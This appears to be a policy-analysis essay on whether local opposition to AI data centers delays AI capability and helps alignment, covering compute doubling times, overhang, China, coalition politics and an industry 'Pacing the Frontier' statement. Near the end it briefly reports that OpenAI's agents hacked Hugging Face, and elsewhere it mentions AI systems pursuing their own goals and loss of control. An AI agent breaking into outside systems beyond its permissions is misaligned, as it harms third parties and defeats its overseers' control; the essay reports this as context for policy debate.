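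The seven-month doubling time for time horizons is out of date, since METR's data for 2024 and 2025 showed one closer to four months. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If their time horizons sped up by the same factor, they may be doubling about every two months.

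| Doubling time | Time to eight doublings | Delay from a lasting 10% cut in growth |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 56 months | 6.2 months |
| Four months | 32 months | 3.6 months |
| Two months | 16 months | 1.8 months |

The same opposition therefore delays AI by fewer months as AI progress speeds up, but the gap in capability stays just under one doubling in every row.

### AI that speeds up research

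METR attributes most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI helping with the research. This challenges Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that only compute drives better algorithms, not human or AI research labor. They made this assumption partly for simplicity, and they state that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research improve AI faster and faster without more compute. They expect their model to fail if such a process begins.

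Their appendix relaxes the assumption by adding human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI could increase research labor much faster than hiring does. If effective labor grew as fast as compute, and kept growing at that rate after compute slowed, the same equation would give a reduction of about a third.

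But AI researchers run on compute too, so a company short of chips can run fewer of them. Its research labor would also grow more slowly, and the reduction would move back toward half. The effect depends on how much research a given amount of compute can support. If that is rising quickly, because each new model does more useful work per chip, opposition to data centers will slow progress at the leading companies less and less.

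METR's finding does not show that this has already happened. It concerns one company and tasks with clear goals. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. And Anthropic gained a lot of compute in 2026, including the capacity it rents from SpaceX. Still, the finding is a good reason to treat the delays calculated above as upper estimates for any given loss of compute.

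### Training or inference first

A company that runs short of compute has to cut research, including training, or the inference it sells to customers. Suppose it uses half its compute for each and loses 10% of the total. If it cuts both equally, its research falls behind by 1.2 months. If it cuts only inference, its research isn't delayed. If it cuts only research, research compute falls by 20% and the delay is about 2.4 months.

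MacCarthy and Klaus expect research to lose more computing power than inference does. In their view, existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, and inference brings in the revenue. They think OpenAI and Anthropic spend so much on training mainly because each fears that the other will pull ahead. If a shortage of data centers makes it harder for any company to pull ahead, all of them can train less without falling behind. Doubts about revenue strengthen this argument, since a company that needs to reassure investors can't easily turn away paying customers.

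Past behavior suggests that during brief computing shortages, AI companies restrict users rather than interrupt training. When demand for ChatGPT's image generator exceeded OpenAI's capacity in March 2025, the company temporarily limited how many images people could make. Companies can also raise prices or slow down service for free users until new chips arrive. Interrupting a training run to keep serving customers would delay the next model, and a company that falls behind may lose those customers anyway.

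The effect also depends on the size of the blocked sites. A few local moratoria would mostly mean higher prices and tighter usage limits for customers, because a company can keep its largest campuses for training. Statewide pauses lasting a year or more, especially in Texas, could affect training too.

A company short of compute may cut its other research before its final training runs. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate that training takes only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, with most of the rest going to experiments. A company could protect its next model by running fewer experiments, but this would delay later models that would have used algorithms from the skipped experiments.

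## Whether the delay helps alignment

A company that is short of compute may cut its safety research along with its other experiments, so a delay in AI capability doesn't automatically help alignment. The argument that it does help rests on four premises:

- Opposition makes powerful AI arrive later than it otherwise would.
- Safety research continues at the same pace in the meantime.
- Governments and companies use the extra time to prepare.
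- No less careful developer takes the lead.

Local moratoria probably delay AI capability by only about two weeks. If every state that might pause does so for a year, the delay is perhaps four months. Advocates of a deliberate slowdown have much longer delays in mind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that slowing down could allow an extra year or two for alignment and testing.

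In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a scenario in which safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. In this scenario, a year of research at the usual pace cuts the risk at any given level of capability by about 64%. By the same formula, four months would cut it by 29% and two weeks by 4%. Delay partly offsets these gains by leaving people exposed to existing models for longer. Gan chose the numbers to match another group's guesses, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

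### Safety research and institutions during a delay

Alignment researchers need chips to train experimental models, study how models work internally and run evaluations. Gan assumes that a leading company uses half its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. If such a company lost 10% of its compute, it would lose twice as much as it uses for safety research, so the effect on alignment depends heavily on which teams lose compute.

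If the company keeps the same split of compute between safety and capability research, then under Gan's assumptions capability research slows by about 5% and safety research doesn't slow at all, because the model ties safety learning to its share of compute rather than the amount. That is optimistic, since an experiment on a large model needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the total. If the company instead halves the safety share, safety learning slows by about 15%, three times as much as capability research.

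Experience suggests that safety teams can lose the competition for compute. In 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then, but Fortune reported the following year that the team never received it. Researchers outside the companies pay for access to models, so they would face the same higher prices and usage limits as other customers.

Some alignment research needs very little compute, and a delay gives researchers longer to study each model before the next one replaces it. But a delay also postpones the stronger models that researchers want to study and use as assistants. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless. The commenter thinks a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have changed nothing, but that AI agents now speed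 up the best alignment researchers so much that six extra months might be decisive. If that is right, a delay helps more the later it comes, but neighbors who oppose a data center can't choose when the delay happens.

A four-month delay could matter if it meant that Congress required tests before a dangerous model was ready instead of afterward. Institutions work slowly, so a two-week delay would rarely make that difference.

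### Compute overhang

A restriction may also create a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power or methods that allows a sudden jump in capability when the restriction ends.

Suppose every country bans new data centers for two years and then lifts the ban overnight. Total compute had been tripling every year before the ban, and chips and algorithms keep improving during it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third. The table shows total compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, starting from 1.

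| Path | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 1 | 9 | 81 | 729 |
| Two-year halt, then a rush that catches up fully | 1 | 3 | 9 | 729 |
| Two-year halt, then ordinary growth | 1 | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| No halt, but compute always grows 1.5-fold a year | 1 | 4.5 | 20 | 91 |

If construction fully catches up after a two-year halt, society gets two years of slower progress and then has to cope with two years' worth of ordinary progress in the third. By the end of that year, AI is as advanced as it would have been without the halt. If growth only returns to its normal rate, the halt delays progress by one year, because algorithms kept improving while construction was stopped.

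The rate at which algorithms improve is very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year, and at the upper end a halt on construction would hardly slow capability gains. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a halt because companies would have less compute for experiments. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which catalogued past innovations and the compute they used, concluded that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

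*Cruxes for overhang* explains that a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly and developers can then catch up. Catching up would be hard. In the example, companies would have to install 26 times the world's original compute in year 3, compared with 18 times without a halt. A large American campus takes about two years from approval to opening, so companies could do this only if they had already prepared sites and stockpiled chips.

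*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a pause in AI development would also reduce investment in chip production, research and infrastructure, and that fewer people would enter the field. One reader replied that a three-year pause would allow three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, giving developers 64 times as much computing for their money. If computing per dollar grew 1.3-fold a year instead, they would get only 2.2 times as much.

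In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found none. A commenter at AI Impacts objects that AI may be different because its main constraint could be compute, which gets cheaper whether or not AI developers pause.

A permanently slower path, as in the table's last row, creates no jump because the restriction never ends. Most non-safety opposition resembles this path more than a sudden halt and release. Local moratoria expire on different dates, and higher grid charges or stricter zoning may never be lifted. Sanders's moratorium bill carries more risk of an overhang, since a single act of Congress would end the halt everywhere at once.

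### China and the Gulf states

How long the United States can delay without falling behind China depends on the size of its lead. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best model with downloadable weights, which was Chinese, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The full gap is probably wider, because American companies use stronger models internally before they release them.

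A rival can take longer to catch up than these figures suggest. In Gan's model, a country six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, because about 81% of the country's initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries and it has less to learn from them as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it would take only 4.4 months. If the 12-month estimate is right, the delays that opposition is likely to cause would shrink the United States' lead but not eliminate it.

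Losing part of the American lead can be dangerous even if China never overtakes the United States. Gan finds that some American safety rules lower the risk from American AI but raise the risk for the world, because they slow development at a late stage, when systems are very capable and a racing rival can catch up.

American zoning disputes do not slow China. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* concludes that rival states probably already have enough hardware for the algorithmic research that developers do now. China is also becoming less dependent on American chips. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported in spring 2026 that domestic manufacturers supplied 41% of China's AI chips, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55%.

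The Gulf states are mainly a possible home for American companies' data centers, not rivals close to the frontier. The United Arab Emirates ranked first in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but war has made the region less attractive. According to Transformer, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to target Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other American companies across the Middle East. *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, lists the Emirates alongside Maine as places that had upset the industry's plans. If computing moved to the Gulf, the United States would keep some control through chip exports but lose the power to inspect the data centers under its own laws.

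A less careful developer in the United States could also gain an advantage, because permit disputes slow the companies that wait for permits. xAI did not wait for permits before starting its turbines.

### Masley's essay on the backlash

Andy Masley, who found the error about water in Karen Hao's book, criticizes exaggerated claims about data centers but also believes in AI risk. In a 2026 essay, he argues that AI could plausibly match the human mind within his lifetime. People might then use it to carry out attacks or seize power, society might come to depend on processes nobody understands, or AI systems might pursue their own goals. He still suspects that the backlash against data centers is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he stresses that he is unsure.

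Masley thinks most opponents are angry about data centers themselves, since few mention anything like loss of control when they explain their views. He also worries that environmental complaints encourage people to dismiss AI as useless. Someone who sees a chatbot as a wasteful toy is unlikely to try it, notice how quickly it improves, or take warnings about its power seriously.

Masley also doesn't expect the backlash to slow AI much. Developers refused by one county usually find another that wants them. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state delays AI by about five to ten hours, even if nobody builds the blocked sites elsewhere. Frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and Masley knows of no successful block on any of them. Restrictions therefore mostly make AI slower and more expensive for the public, while the training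 he fears continues.

Masley also sees political costs. Voters may come to regard a data center ban as the toughest position on AI, so a politician who supports one can claim to have dealt with the issue. Pressure to spread computing among smaller or foreign sites would make frontier training harder to monitor. His one major exception is a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy. He says he could be badly wrong if the backlash leads to one.

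Masley would refuse to repeat false claims about water even if they did slow AI. He compares the situation to the 1930s, when a few people could foresee nuclear weapons but nobody knew how countries would behave once they had them. He argues that working this out required open debate among people who trusted one another. Safety advocates already make claims that sound wild, so he thinks they especially need to be honest about simple facts. Bad statistics would also attract supporters who don't check claims. Masley knows of no AI safety group that uses the false water claims, and no senior figure in the field has asked him to stop correcting them.

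Narayanan's estimate of a delay of hours may fit a typical state, but it is too low for the largest ones. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the American capacity due in 2028. Under the same generous assumptions that give a four-month delay for all the exposed states, losing a year of new capacity in Texas would delay AI by more than two months. Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus in New Mexico, also shows that opponents can set back a very large site by two years.

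Masley's reading of the polls is also disputed. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* notes that 75% of Americans oppose local data centers and that support is lower than for a coal plant, which does far more damage to health. It concludes that physical harm can't be the real objection. But people may believe data centers are more harmful than they are, as Masley argues. The Annenberg surveys support his reading, since opposition to data centers grew in 2026 while fear of AI did not.

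### The case for joining the opponents

Masley judges the backlash mainly by how much it slows AI and how it affects public debate. Those who want safety advocates to join the backlash care more about political power. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, who led outreach to the left at Humans First, says that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together." McCoy thinks Congress will write AI laws for whichever groups turn up, and that there are too few safety advocates to have enough influence alone.

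There is some evidence that safety advocates need to appeal to other concerns to win public support. In a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament agreed with its arguments but said she could not act without public support. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns about extinction, thinks safety advocates must take "side roads" through concerns about children, jobs and data centers, because warning people about extinction directly has failed.

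An alliance could also get safety demands into laws written for other reasons. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* suggests asking a county that is banning data centers to add a clause against releasing untested AI models there. The clause would probably not survive a legal challenge, but it would make people ask what an untested model is. A commenter replied that a local ban gives neighbors what they want, but someone worried about the whole world gains nothing if the data center moves, and may be worse off if it moves beyond the reach of the law.

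None of this requires repeating false claims about water, and Masley himself wants good relations with people who oppose data centers. The harder problem is that residents who have stopped a data center may not campaign for model testing in return.

### Attention, laws and concessions

Officials often respond to the backlash with measures unrelated to the safety of AI models. In August 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described new restrictions on data centers from Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania. The restrictions cover energy costs, community engagement, jobs, transparency and environmental protection, and give towns more say over construction. A company could meet all of these conditions and still train a dangerous model at the site.

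Trading away safety regulation for protection against higher electricity bills would do harm. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Trump's March 2026 plan for AI offers some protection against higher electricity rates while seeking to override state AI regulation. If Congress adopted it, states could lose the power to require safety tests. Companies would probably welcome this trade.

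Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* warns that moratoriums may quiet residents for a while without slowing the national build-out. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* urges safety advocates to teach legislators about alignment and the risk of AI-designed bioweapons rather than waste political capital on moratoriums.

Cases in which one issue has crowded out the other are hard to find. A clear example would be a testing bill that failed because lawmakers had spent the session on data centers. New York enacted a law on frontier models in December 2025, and its legislature passed the data center bill six months later. Sanders followed his moratorium bill with one aimed at superintelligence. The agencies that study water and power lines would not otherwise be testing AI models, so their work on data centers doesn't take time away from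 safety. Floor time in Congress is scarcer, but Sanders's moratorium bill has used none.

There is equally little evidence that the backlash brings new people to AI safety. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes land-use fights as a proxy for anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) calls opposition to data centers a starting point for regulating and taxing AI, but names the power of technology companies as the greatest existential risk. People whose concern shifts from data centers' water use to corporate power have come to care about AI policy, but not necessarily about alignment.

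Nuclear power is a discouraging precedent. Protests, rising costs and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island helped nearly stop American reactor construction for decades. Utilities burned more coal instead, which killed far more people through air pollution. Meanwhile, the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986. Opposition to the visible power plants did not control the weapons, which needed their own treaties. The limits on nuclear power also weakened once there was enough demand. The AI Now Institute notes that the federal government has backed a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island plant, whose power will go to Microsoft's data centers.

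### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their main fear is that AI will soon automate AI research, and that capability will then grow faster than people can understand or control it.

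The list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The number soon passed 1,200. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

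| Company | Signatories by the evening of July 28 | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These counts come from Mowshowitz, who quotes an estimate that took each company's staff size from LinkedIn. He also notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. The signatories are a small minority, but they include many of the people who direct the research.

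One week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the attack led OpenAI to pause its model training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development. Each company might be safer if they all slowed down, but any company that slowed down alone would expect to lose to its competitors.

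An agreed slowdown could solve that problem because it would bind every leading developer at the same time, with a neutral body to check that they complied. A county that blocks one company's data center doesn't bind the other companies or set up any such check. Governments could also time an agreed slowdown to start when models became dangerous and end when safety research had caught up, whereas a zoning dispute starts when a company wants land and may end when it offers enough money.

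The two kinds of slowdown also differ in how much compute they leave for safety research. Companies that agreed to stop capability research could give the freed chips to safety researchers. Gan calculates that if compute quadruples during a one-year pause, a company can afterward repeat its planned research using an eighth of its compute instead of half, which leaves much more for safety. Blocking data centers removes this advantage because it leaves everyone with fewer chips.

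The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists three objections to the statement: that China might not wait, that the executives who signed could simply slow their own companies, and that large companies may want rules that keep out smaller rivals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording was too soft for a technology that might destroy civilization. The statement created no mechanism for slowing AI, so it had not delayed anything by itself.

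In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, without waiting for the federal government.

Even a good agreement may not last. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a pause between two countries whose compute keeps growing. At the start, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret, but after two years it would need less than six months, leaving the other side less time to respond. Under Gan's assumptions, cooperation can hold for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Slower data center construction in both countries would give an agreement more time, but local residents and electricity customers in the United States can slow construction only there.
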